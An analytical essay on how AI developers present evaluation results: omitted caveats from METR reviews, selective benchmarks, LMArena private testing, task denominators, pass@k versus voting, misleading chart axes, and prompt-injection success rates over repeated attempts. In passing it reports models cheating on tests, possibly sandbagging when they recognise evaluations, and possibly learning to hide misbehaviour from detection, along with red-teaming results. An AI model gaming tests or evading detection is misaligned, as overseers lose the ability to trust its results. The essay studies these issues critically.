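Leaving the uncertainty out of a quotation makes a rough estimate look exact. People complain about this omission most readily, and it is often the easiest to fix, since an interval takes only a few characters. For Sol, though, an interval alone would have left out the doubt over cheating. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If so, more evaluations will have results like Sol's, which a single number and interval cannot represent.

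A finding quoted without its scope can seem to cover more than the evaluator assessed. METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed low risk "for these threat models", meaning two routes to catastrophe: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that copies itself and survives outside human control. It did not assess the model's alignment or its usefulness for making weapons. Its forecast covered six months and assumed no major breakthrough. Without the phrase "for these threat models", the conclusion would read as a claim that the model is safe in general. Scope also limits what readers can infer from a score about ordinary work. METR noted that earlier models could solve hour-long coding problems and still make catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine or organise a simple party.

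Limits on time and access matter most when an evaluator reports finding nothing wrong, because an outsider with two weeks is much less likely to find a problem than one with two months. METR received the final version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 7, 2025. On November 12 it learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally run the tests again, and on November 14 it sent OpenAI a preliminary report. The main results date from after the warning. A reader who knew this schedule would put less weight on METR's failure to find evidence of deliberate underperformance, though the schedule does not make the results wrong.

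A quotation can also omit the date of the evidence. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, with observations that METR (2026) had made on September 23 from API access and some information from the company. By then, METR had finished a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on much more internal information. METR's agreed text refers readers to that study. Someone who quoted the observations without that reference would present a view nearly seven weeks old as METR's latest.

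Evaluators sometimes caution that a model may have known it was being tested. Omitting this caveat can be worse than omitting a confidence interval, because test awareness can bias results in ways that extra runs won't average out. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would elsewhere, and one that recognises a test of dangerous skills may deliberately do worse. In its review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It also warned that test awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment and that misbehaviour might remain undetected. A developer could quote the agreement accurately but leave out the warning.

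Apparent improvements can need caveats too. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 card that Apollo Research found Sol mentioning that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI includes Apollo's warning that the model may simply have become less open about its suspicions. METR made a similar point about cheating, saying that it could become more worried if future models show much less visible misbehaviour, because they may have learned to avoid detection. A developer that announces a fall in cheating will need to include this warning, despite an obvious incentive to leave it out.

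The most damaging caveat to drop is probably one about where the evaluator's evidence came from. People value an outside evaluation as a second source, so readers who don't know that its conclusion depends on the developer's statements count the same evidence twice. METR listed the assurances from OpenAI that it relied on when evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These included that OpenAI had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that nobody at the company knew of evidence that would contradict METR's core results, and that the model did not perform critical safety work inside the company. METR wrote that it had not verified these statements and had assumed they were true.

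Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 credited "external testing" with findings that matched Anthropic's own low assessment of risk from automated research. But for that generation of models, METR (2026) described its assessment of Mythos 5.1 as based primarily on background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own to complement this material. Anthropic could have more accurately written "external review of our data, with some testing", so that readers would know most of the new evidence about the model had come from Anthropic. OpenAI was more careful about Sol when it wrote that METR had considered results "shared by OpenAI".

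### Whether a link to the full report is enough

OpenAI can reasonably reply that the first line of its summary linked to METR's report, which contains every missing figure and footnote. Even if most readers don't follow the link, a few journalists and researchers can do so and report what the summary left out.

The coverage of Sol gives this argument some support. eWEEK and The Decoder both published figures that do not appear in OpenAI's paragraph, so the full report was reaching a wider audience. But METR had published it on June 26, 2026, and OpenAI's card is dated July 9, so the journalists may have found the report without OpenAI's help. The argument also depends on the missing caveat being newsworthy. Journalists will readily write about a model that cheats on tests, but hardly any will write about an evaluator that had ten business days and five tasks.

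OpenAI could find out what share of readers follow the link by dividing the clicks on it in the web version of the card by the number of people who open that section. METR could count visitors who arrive from OpenAI's site, but it would miss many who clicked the link in a downloaded copy. Neither count would show what readers understood. It would be easier to collect the articles and policy papers that cite OpenAI's card on this point and see how many include a fact found only in METR's report.

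The most direct test would be an experiment like the one Boutron and colleagues ran on health news. Researchers could randomly assign readers to OpenAI's summary with its link, the same summary with METR's figures and reservations added, or METR's full report, then ask them how reliable the measurement was and whether METR's involvement amounted to oversight. The researchers would need to compare the whole groups rather than only the people who clicked the link, since those people are likely to be more careful readers anyway. If the group with the link gave much the same answers as the group with the full report, OpenAI's defence would hold for this summary.

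METR's agreed text on Opus 5.5 is in the same card as Anthropic's executive summary, so readers can find it without opening another document. But they would need a reason to look for it, and the phrase "external testing" doesn't name METR or indicate that its work had limits.

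## Choosing which benchmarks and scores to show

A developer can quote every caveat and still mislead readers by choosing which results to show. If it compares its model with an equally good rival on twenty benchmarks, its model has an 87% chance of leading on at least eight by luck alone, which is enough for a flattering table.

Outsiders cannot see the results that a developer leaves out, but they can compare what different developers include. The most thorough comparison is *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026), which catalogues the benchmarks that large developers named when they announced models in 2025.

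### What developers named in 2025

Baack and colleagues picked eleven developers by their standing on LMArena's leaderboard and in Stanford University's annual AI Index. Seven are American or European, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and four are Chinese. The researchers read the main announcement for each of 139 model releases and recorded by hand every benchmark it mentioned. Twenty-seven announcements mentioned no benchmarks. The other 112 mentioned 231 different benchmarks in total, counting minor variants of the same test as one.

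The researchers then classified each benchmark by what its makers said it measured, using eight broad categories and 22 narrower ones. AI developers' labels varied too much to rely on. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as a coding test, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence" between releases. One researcher did the classifying and discussed it with the other two, so the study didn't measure how often independent classifiers would have agreed.

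Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, was the most common and appeared in 46.8% of releases. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Someone comparing two new models from their announcements may therefore find few benchmarks in common.

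Companies also write many of the tests. Across the collection, 43.9% of benchmark authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. Among the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers used, industry's share was 64.5%. Many of these authors work for companies other than the one quoting the score, but 36 of the benchmarks came wholly or partly from a developer that used them on its own models. OpenAI alone named ten of its own benchmarks.

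A developer that writes a test decides which abilities count and may know much about the answers. It can gain similar influence by paying for a test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Baack and colleagues counted authors' employers, so their figures would not include this kind of funding.

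### Does the variety show cherry-picking?

If every developer named only the tests on which its model did well, the result would look much like this, but there could also be innocent reasons for it. The releases include models that generate images, audio or video, and developers have little reason to give these the same tests as a coding model. Also, 28.1% of the benchmarks came out during 2025, and a test published in November could appear in only the few launches that followed.

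The study covers announcements but not system cards, so a score missing from an announcement may well appear in the system card. This matters especially for safety tests. The researchers found none in the announcements, but developers usually report them in the card. With only one year of data, the researchers also could not tell whether developers' choices were becoming more or less alike.

The biggest limitation is that nobody outside a company can count the scores it never published. Baack and colleagues think developers probably ran more benchmarks than they named, but they cite earlier work for this and did not measure it. *GardenBench* (2026), a proposal for a small daily test of AI models, cites their study to support the claim that developers often publish their evaluations selectively. The claim is plausible, but the study's counts can't establish it without a list of the tests a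 developer ran, including the results it left out.

One indirect way to look for the missing scores is to see how models do on tests that developers don't advertise. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an Epoch AI study with co-authors at Google DeepMind and funding from that company. Their statistical model estimates an AI model's overall ability from its scores on many benchmarks. They ran it once on nine benchmarks that at least one of eight large developers had reported, and once on ten that none of them had. All nineteen dated from 2024 or later, which kept the two sets similar in difficulty.

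Models looked more able on the advertised tests, but only by 0.12 units, which is less than three months of progress at the rate the researchers measured (0.55 units a year). When they divided the benchmarks at random instead, about 22% of the divisions on average produced a gap at least as large, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

This is some evidence that advertised scores are not wildly unrepresentative, but it is weaker evidence about any single launch. A benchmark counted as advertised if one developer had reported it once, so the method would miss a company that reports a benchmark only when its model comes out ahead. Nineteen benchmarks are also too few to detect a small bias reliably.

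### What picking the best does to a score

Choosing the highest of several measurements makes a score too high even if each measurement is honest. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all equally good, and measures each one with a standard error of 10 rating points. About 93.3% of the random errors in such measurements fall below +15 points, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about one half. The highest of the ten ratings is therefore more than 15 points too high about half the time, and 15.4 points too high on average.

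The excess depends on how many versions the developer tries and how precisely it measures them:

| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best, standard error 10 | Average excess of the best, standard error 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

Most of the excess comes from the first few versions. Halving the standard error halves it, but takes about four times as much data.

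In practice, versions differ in quality. Suppose the true ratings of the ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is still 10. The highest measured rating will then be about 34 points above the average of the ten. About 27 of those points are real, because the developer has found a better version, and about 7 are luck. A 2025 dispute over LMArena was largely about whether to count the real part of such a gain as a distortion.

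### Private testing on LMArena

LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, turns visitors' votes into ratings with a method called the Bradley-Terry model. On its scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where A and B are the two ratings. A lead of 15 points means winning about 52% of the time, and a lead of 100 points about 64%. A lead of 15 points would be hard for a user to notice, but ratings are often so close together that it can move a model up several places.

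*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that a few large developers were using private tests to rank higher on the leaderboard. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on that leaderboard, and others at universities including Princeton and Stanford. The study drew on about two million votes and covered 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. The researchers also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site in early 2025, which let them spot unreleased models under code names.

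"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 models that Meta tested privately on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta tested another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. No academic laboratory had any. The researchers could not see these models' ratings, so the count of 27 shows how many tries Meta had, but not how much it gained from them.

To estimate the gain, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models with an average rating of 1,200 and recorded the best rating as the number of versions grew. Their reported results are inconsistent, with testing ten versions adding about 100 points in one place and testing twenty adding about 50 in another.

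Their experiment on the live site is better evidence. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had an interval of roughly 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. With errors of that size, two identical models will differ by 11 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model. These received 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality.

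LMArena first replied that it published a score only for the model a developer went on to release. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed and wrote that this didn't address the paper's point. The reply is weak because if a developer sees all its private ratings and then releases the top-rated model, the published score is still the highest of many.

Arena made a better case in a longer response, objecting that the simulated gain of 100 points depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed. In Arena's own simulation, based on real votes, the gain was about 11 points for fifty versions with 3,000 votes. The accompanying note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that the error shrinks as votes accumulate, and argues that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best version.

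Arena's 11 points are close to the table's figure for fifty versions and a standard error of 5. The 17-point gap in Cohere's experiment is about what a standard error of 10 would produce. So the two sides' evidence on luck is compatible, and most of the difference comes from how many votes they assume. Arena is right that luck alone would not produce a 100-point gain under these conditions.

Singh and colleagues have a good point about fairness. A developer that tests 27 versions will usually rank above an equally skilled one that tests only one, partly through luck and partly because it can pick the version voters like best. That version may not be what customers need. Meta entered a Llama 4 model customised to appeal to voters, as LMArena complained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Arena answers that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that its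 policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. But this policy still favours companies that can afford to build many versions.

Arena also says that the error soon disappears because new users keep voting after the release. This helps someone who checks the leaderboard a few months later, but a launch post quotes the first-day rating. If the leaderboard pools all votes, an initial excess of 15 points will still be between 7 and 8 points once the public has cast as many votes as the private testers did.

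In its response, Arena promised to mark a rating "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. It went somewhat further in September 2025, when, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began tagging any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. The tag is useful, but a developer can omit it when quoting the rating. It also doesn't show how many versions the developer tried, which readers would need to know to estimate the excess. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit how many versions each developer could test, such as three at a time.

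### Rivals and settings in comparison tables

Launch posts usually compare the new model with others, which gives the developer more choices. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), a guide for researchers, warns that anyone who claims a win can choose the competitors, run the tests on them, and choose which benchmarks to report.

A developer that copies a rival's score from elsewhere may have several to choose from. For GPT-5, *Evaluation Cards* found 213 published results on 118 benchmarks from 19 organisations. The scores on one mathematics test, MATH-500, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. A competitor whose own model scored 95% could present it as about ten points ahead of GPT-5 or about four points behind, depending on which published score it cited. Differences in settings may explain the range, but readers can rarely check, because 202 of the 213 results were published without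 at least one of two basic settings, which control the randomness of the model's answers and their maximum length.

The alternative is to run the rivals' models again under the same conditions. *The novelty exposed* notes with approval that the French company Mistral did this when it released Mistral 7B. Even then, a developer has little incentive to look for settings that suit its rivals. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* describes how Chandak and colleagues re-examined seven papers that credited a training method with improving models' reasoning. They could not reproduce the improvements, because the papers had reported much lower starting scores than other sources gave for the same models. These were research papers, but a company launching a product could easily make the same mistake. Printing the rival's own published score next to the rerun score would expose the mistake.

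Developers also choose the settings for their own models. In the launch post for Astra, OpenAI reported its models' best score at any level of reasoning effort. If five levels were equally good and each score had a standard error of one point, the best score would be about 1.2 points too high on average. Higher effort often improves a model's answers, so much of the advantage from choosing the best level is probably real, but customers who use a cheaper setting won't get it.

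Accurate scores can also give a different impression from an overall ranking, as in Astra's launch table. The most prominent results in the post suggest a large advance, but Astra only matched its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. OpenAI included the index result in the same post, so a careful reader could correct the first impression.

The index doesn't show which model is best either. Artificial Analysis also had to choose its tests, and a model can improve greatly in one ability without changing its average score much. The index's advantage is that Artificial Analysis uses the same tests for every model and doesn't sell any of them.

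### The developers' case for choosing

Developers have good reasons not to report the same tests forever. One is that benchmarks wear out, as Ho and colleagues' statistical model makes clear. In that model, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and α sets how steeply scores rise with ability. Take α to be 4, and two models half a unit apart, which is nearly a year of progress. On a benchmark whose difficulty lies midway between them, they would score 27% and 73%. On one that is a full unit too easy for the weaker model, they would score 98.2% and 99.8%. Readers lose very little when a developer drops the easier test.

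The benchmark choices that Baack and colleagues recorded are consistent with this. MMLU, which dates from 2020, was the most popular benchmark for fully open-source models in 2025 but only the 35th most popular for closed models, which include many of the strongest models.

Models also have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Anthropic can reasonably lead with software tests when it is selling a coding tool. If it called the same model the most capable available, readers would also need to know about the image tests.

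Developers can also fairly argue that there are too many tests to show them all, since few people would read a launch post with 118 rows. But a developer could keep the table short by fixing the list of tests before it sees the scores, or by putting the full results in the system card.

A developer could also choose benchmarks that its competitors use. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) chose which benchmarks to check for errors by taking the main tables in five release reports, from Anthropic, OpenAI and three Chinese developers, and keeping only the benchmarks that at least two of the reports used. A developer that followed the same rule for its main table could still add other tests, but it could not leave out a common one on which it had done badly.

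Developers' behaviour in 2025 gives limited support to another defence they could offer, that they leave out benchmarks with faulty questions. That July, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the test's mentions in that year's announcements came after this report. Developers may have kept it so that readers could compare new models with old ones. That is a respectable reason, but it is equally a reason to keep reporting tests on which a rival has moved ahead.

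These choices affect researchers as well as customers. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), a statistical study of 34 models from ten developers, took all its scores from developers' documents and leaderboards. If developers leave out their weak results, such studies will tend to omit them too.

Comparing a developer's successive launch posts can help readers tell whether it dropped a benchmark because the test had stopped being informative or because the new score was embarrassing. If the previous model scored 97%, the test had probably stopped being informative. If the previous model scored 60% and a competitor has since reached 75%, the developer should explain why the test is gone.

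## Denominators, repeated attempts and chart scales

A score's denominator is the number of tasks, attempts or cases used to calculate it. A developer can choose a fair benchmark and keep the evaluator's caveats but still mislead readers by changing the denominator, or by plotting accurate numbers on a scale that exaggerates the differences. Readers can often correct for this with simple arithmetic, but only if the developer has published the counts.

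### Leaving out some of the tasks

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 tasks, each a real problem from an open-source Python project. The model gets the code and a description of the problem, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI counted only 477 tasks. A note under the chart explained that the solutions to the other 23 "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure", and a footnote listed them. This is a sensible reason to exclude them, because a model's failure means very little if the known correct fix also fails on the tester's machines.

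A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks is about 357 successes. (No whole number of successes out of 477 rounds to 74.9%, so OpenAI presumably averaged several runs.) If GPT-5 had failed all 23 omitted tasks, its score over the full 500 would be 71.5%. If it had solved them all, it would be 76.1%. In general, when a model scores r on n tasks out of N,

lowest possible full score = rn / N

highest possible full score = (rn + N − n) / N

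and the gap between the two is the share of tasks left out, here 4.6 points.

OpenAI left the same tasks out when it scored its earlier model o3 at 69.1%, so the omission did not distort that comparison. It matters more for comparisons with Anthropic's models. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* compared GPT-5's 74.9% with Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5%. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Anthropic had used 489 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but all 500 for later models. To match 74.5% over 500 tasks, GPT-5 would have needed to solve about 15 of the missing 23, or 66%. It could well have done so, since 66% is below its average on the other tasks, but there is no way to tell from the published score. The standard error of a score like this is about 1.9 points with 500 tasks, so a lead of 0.4 points meant little whichever denominator OpenAI used.

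Epoch AI describes leaving tasks out as fairly common, and excludes 16 that don't run reliably on its machines. Scores published under the same benchmark name have therefore covered 477, 484, 489 or 500 tasks. Anthropic excluded a much larger share for Claude Opus 5, dropping 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation. In those 34, even the original program failed more than a tenth of the hidden tests. Opus 5 reached 93% on the remaining 166. If every task counts equally, its score on all 200 could be anywhere from 77% to 94%. Anthropic compared the 93% only with its own models' scores on the same tasks, which is fair, but it isn't comparable with a rival's score on the full 200.

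A developer can also lead with one part of a benchmark that has several. OpenAI put GPT-5's score of 96.7% on the telecom part of τ2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, near the top of its post. GPT-5 scored 81.1% on the retail part, about a point above o3, and 62.6% on the airline part, about two points below o3. The plain average of the three parts is 80.1% for GPT-5 and 67.7% for o3. OpenAI named the telecom part whenever it quoted the figure and printed all three results in a table at the end. It also had a reason to feature telecom, which was two months old and on which no model had scored above 49% in the original publication. However, o3 scored 58.2% in OpenAI's own run, which is a better baseline for measuring the gain.

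The reported size of an improvement also depends on the denominator. On Aider polyglot, a test of code editing, GPT-5 scored 88.0% and o3 scored 79.6%. The difference can correctly be described as a gain of 8.4 points, an 11% higher score, or 41% fewer errors. The same gain in points gives a larger percentage reduction in errors when scores are already high. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had cut the error rate by one third, which understates the reduction implied by its own table.

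Critics of developers make the same mistakes. After someone retested Claude Opus 4.6 on the BridgeBench benchmark, people took the lower score as proof that the model had got worse. The news site BeInCrypto reported that the earlier score of 87.6% came from six tasks and the new one from thirty. On the six tasks in both tests, the score fell only to 85.4%, mostly because of one extra fabrication.

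SWE-bench Verified has since lost most of its value because of problems that affect far more than the 23 tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Many of the tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recite parts of some tasks or their solutions. If those 82 tasks were close to impossible without inside knowledge, a model that lacked it would struggle to score far above 84%. By September 2026 the top score was 97.0%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, and the firm had stopped running new models on the benchmark. Repairs to the test may explain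 some of that rise, and memorization probably explains some of it too.

### One attempt, many attempts and a vote

A model can give different answers to the same question, so testers often ask more than once. They commonly score the answers in one of three ways. Single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1, is the share of attempts that succeed. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. A majority vote, which developers label cons@k for "consensus", takes the most common of k answers as the model's final answer.

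If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The result of a vote among the attempts also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. The table below assumes 64 attempts, a single common wrong answer and a coin toss to settle ties.

| Chance of success on one attempt | At least one success in 64 | Majority vote of 64 |
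|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 95% |
| 40% | 100% | 5% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 0% |

Voting makes a model look more reliable on problems it usually gets right, and worse on problems where it usually makes the same mistake. It suits mathematics competitions such as AIME particularly well because their answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers tend to differ from one another and the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes.

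Single-attempt accuracy is the right measure for someone who asks a chatbot a question once. Success in any of k attempts is the right one when something can pick out the good answer, as when a programmer has a complete set of tests or a mathematician has a proof checker. A vote needs no checker, but it takes 64 runs to get one answer.

In February 2025, Elon Musk's xAI mixed these measures in a launch chart for Grok 3. The chart showed two versions of Grok 3 beating OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025. The Grok 3 scores were based on votes across 64 samples, while the scores beside them came from single attempts. An OpenAI employee objected publicly, and others at the company pointed out that the chart left out o3-mini-high's score from a 64-sample vote, according to ChainCatcher's *OpenAI employees publicly accused xAI's latest AI model Grok3* (2025).

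On single attempts, the order was reversed. According to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*, Grok 3 scored 77.3, the smaller Grok 3 mini 82, and o3-mini-high 86.6. xAI had published the two Grok scores in the same announcement, but a reader of the chart would have had no reason to look for them.

Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, replied that xAI was following OpenAI's own practice. If OpenAI had drawn charts the same way, that would weaken its complaint, but readers still couldn't tell from xAI's chart which model was better at mathematics. The corrected numbers are not strong evidence either, because AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. Each is worth 3.3 points, so o3-mini-high's lead over Grok 3 mini comes to fewer than two problems.

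### How many tries does an attacker get?

For safety tests, the most relevant measure is often whether any of k attempts succeeds, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If a safeguard stops 99% of attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

Real attempts are not independent, and the published results below show how far off the formula can be. They are for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from the technology news site VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic. Gray Swan, an outside security firm, ran the benchmark for Opus 4.5 and helped build the one for the two newer models.

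| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overshoots every time, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so extra attempts mostly break the easy ones again. Readers therefore can't work out from an average rate per attempt how often repeated attempts will succeed. OpenAI's attack success rate of 0.21% for Astra could mean a rate over 100 attempts as low as 0.21%, if attacks always succeed in a few scenarios and never in the rest, or as high as 19%, if the attempts are independent.

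The best remedy is to publish both rates, as Anthropic did in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. For coding and computer use it ran Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with practice. For web browsing it used its own set of attacks by professional red-teamers. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking and no extra safeguards:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once |
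|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

Coding and computer use have almost the same attack success rate per attempt, but the attacker broke 33% of the coding scenarios and only 7% of the computer-use scenarios. In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successes were in one scenario. Coding had about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts. If these had been spread at random, they would have hit around 27 of the 40 scenarios instead of about 13, so the weakness was fairly concentrated in coding too.

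The two rates can also move in opposite directions. When Anthropic switched on its filters for Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. This may well be chance, but a developer that reported only one rate could make the filters look helpful or harmful, depending on which rate it chose.

The rate per attempt is useful for judging the risk from an untargeted attack. If someone plants a malicious instruction on a popular web page and a million agents each read it once, a rate of 0.2% means about 2,000 compromised agents. When an attacker targets one company's system and can keep trying, the rate per scenario is more relevant. Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk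 detection each time they fail. That seems right for most attackers. For a company that locks out a sender after ten suspicious messages, the rate at ten attempts is more relevant than the rate at 200.

A comparison can be fair even when the models faced different numbers of attempts. Anthropic noted that attacks succeeded more often with one attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol (3.1%) than with fifteen on Opus 5 (2.0%). It stated both numbers of attempts, and the mismatch favoured Sol, so the comparison supports the claim that Opus 5 was harder to attack on this benchmark. In xAI's chart, the mismatch favoured xAI's own model.

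Results depend on the setting as well as the number of attempts. In the tests of Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported, 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment all failed, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical screen, 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Quoting only "0% over 200 attempts" would be accurate but would mislead anyone who planned to let the model use a screen.

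The denominator matters more for a result of zero than for most results. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browsing scenarios. By a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases), the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence. That estimate also assumes that future attackers are no better than the testers. Willison (2026) made this point about another system, arguing that 6,000 failed attacks gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

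A very large number of attempts can make a model look worse than it is. In *Your AI agent can be compromised*, Dziemian (2026) reported for Gray Swan that 464 people had made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, about 21,000 per model, and that no model was immune. Even a model that let through one attack in 10,000 would have an 88% chance of failing at least once in 21,000 attacks, so readers can learn little from this result about how the models differ.

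Developers vary considerably in what they disclose. VentureBeat compared four of them in 2026 and found that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 gave results for several different numbers of attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score on a set of known attacks. Google had published no prompt-injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

### Axes, bars and bold type

Charts can also mislead when their numbers are correct. The EvalEval Coalition's *The AI Evaluation Chart Crisis* (2025) points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5, it drew the bar for the model's 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified taller than the bar for o3's 69.1%. OpenAI later posted corrected charts and, according to PC Gamer, added the note about 477 tasks at the same time.

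A bar chart exaggerates the differences between scores if its axis starts above zero. If two bars stand for scores a and b and the axis starts at m, the first bar is (a − m) / (b − m) times as tall as the second. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and Claude Fable 5 scored 87.4%. The bar for Opus 5 would be 4% taller on an axis that starts at zero, and 2.4 times as tall on one that starts at 85. A shortened axis can still help readers see small differences when all the scores are high, but points or lines are then better than bars, because people read a bar by its length.

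In July 2026, critics accused Anthropic of doing this and of highlighting results selectively in a chart for Claude Opus 5. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought the cause was carelessness rather than hype.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* presents the scores as images. In the text, Anthropic called Opus 5 the new state of the art on coding and knowledge-work tests such as Frontier-Bench and GDPval-AA, but conceded that it remained behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity. On July 26, two days after the launch, the page's only footnote described how Anthropic had run Frontier-Bench. The text included no correction notice and no information about where any axis started. Anthropic could have replaced an image without changing the text, so the lack of a notice does not prove that the chart stayed the same, but a reader who visited the page that day would not have learned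 of any problem.

Anthropic was more open in the system card. Under a figure showing behavioural audit scores from 1 to 10, it warned that it had cut many panels off below 10, so that differences between bars were "visually magnified". Cutting off the top of the scale is a milder fault than cutting off the bottom, because the bars still start at 1, the lowest possible score, and their relative lengths are right. But readers can't easily see how far all the models are from 10, the worst score. A difference of 0.3 points fills 3% of a panel that runs from 1 to 10, and 30% of one that stops at 2.

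The card's summary table of scores is also relevant to the complaint about highlighting. Anthropic put the best score in each of its 17 rows in bold. Opus 5 has the highest score in ten rows, ties in one and trails in six, though Anthropic gave no score for GPT-5.6 Sol in three of those ten. In the text of the launch post, Anthropic mentions several of the wins and admits that Opus 5 came just short of Fable 5 on another coding test, but doesn't mention DeepSWE or ARC-AGI-2, on which Sol did better. So the table is fair to rivals where it has their scores, and the launch text is considerably more selective.

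Bold type makes every win look the same. In this table, Fable 5 beats Opus 5 on FrontierCode by 53.5 to 53.4, and Opus 5 beats Sol on Frontier-Bench by 43.3 to 34.4. The first gap is almost certainly noise. The Frontier-Bench gap shrinks to 44.4 against 37.5 when Anthropic runs both models itself with the same software.

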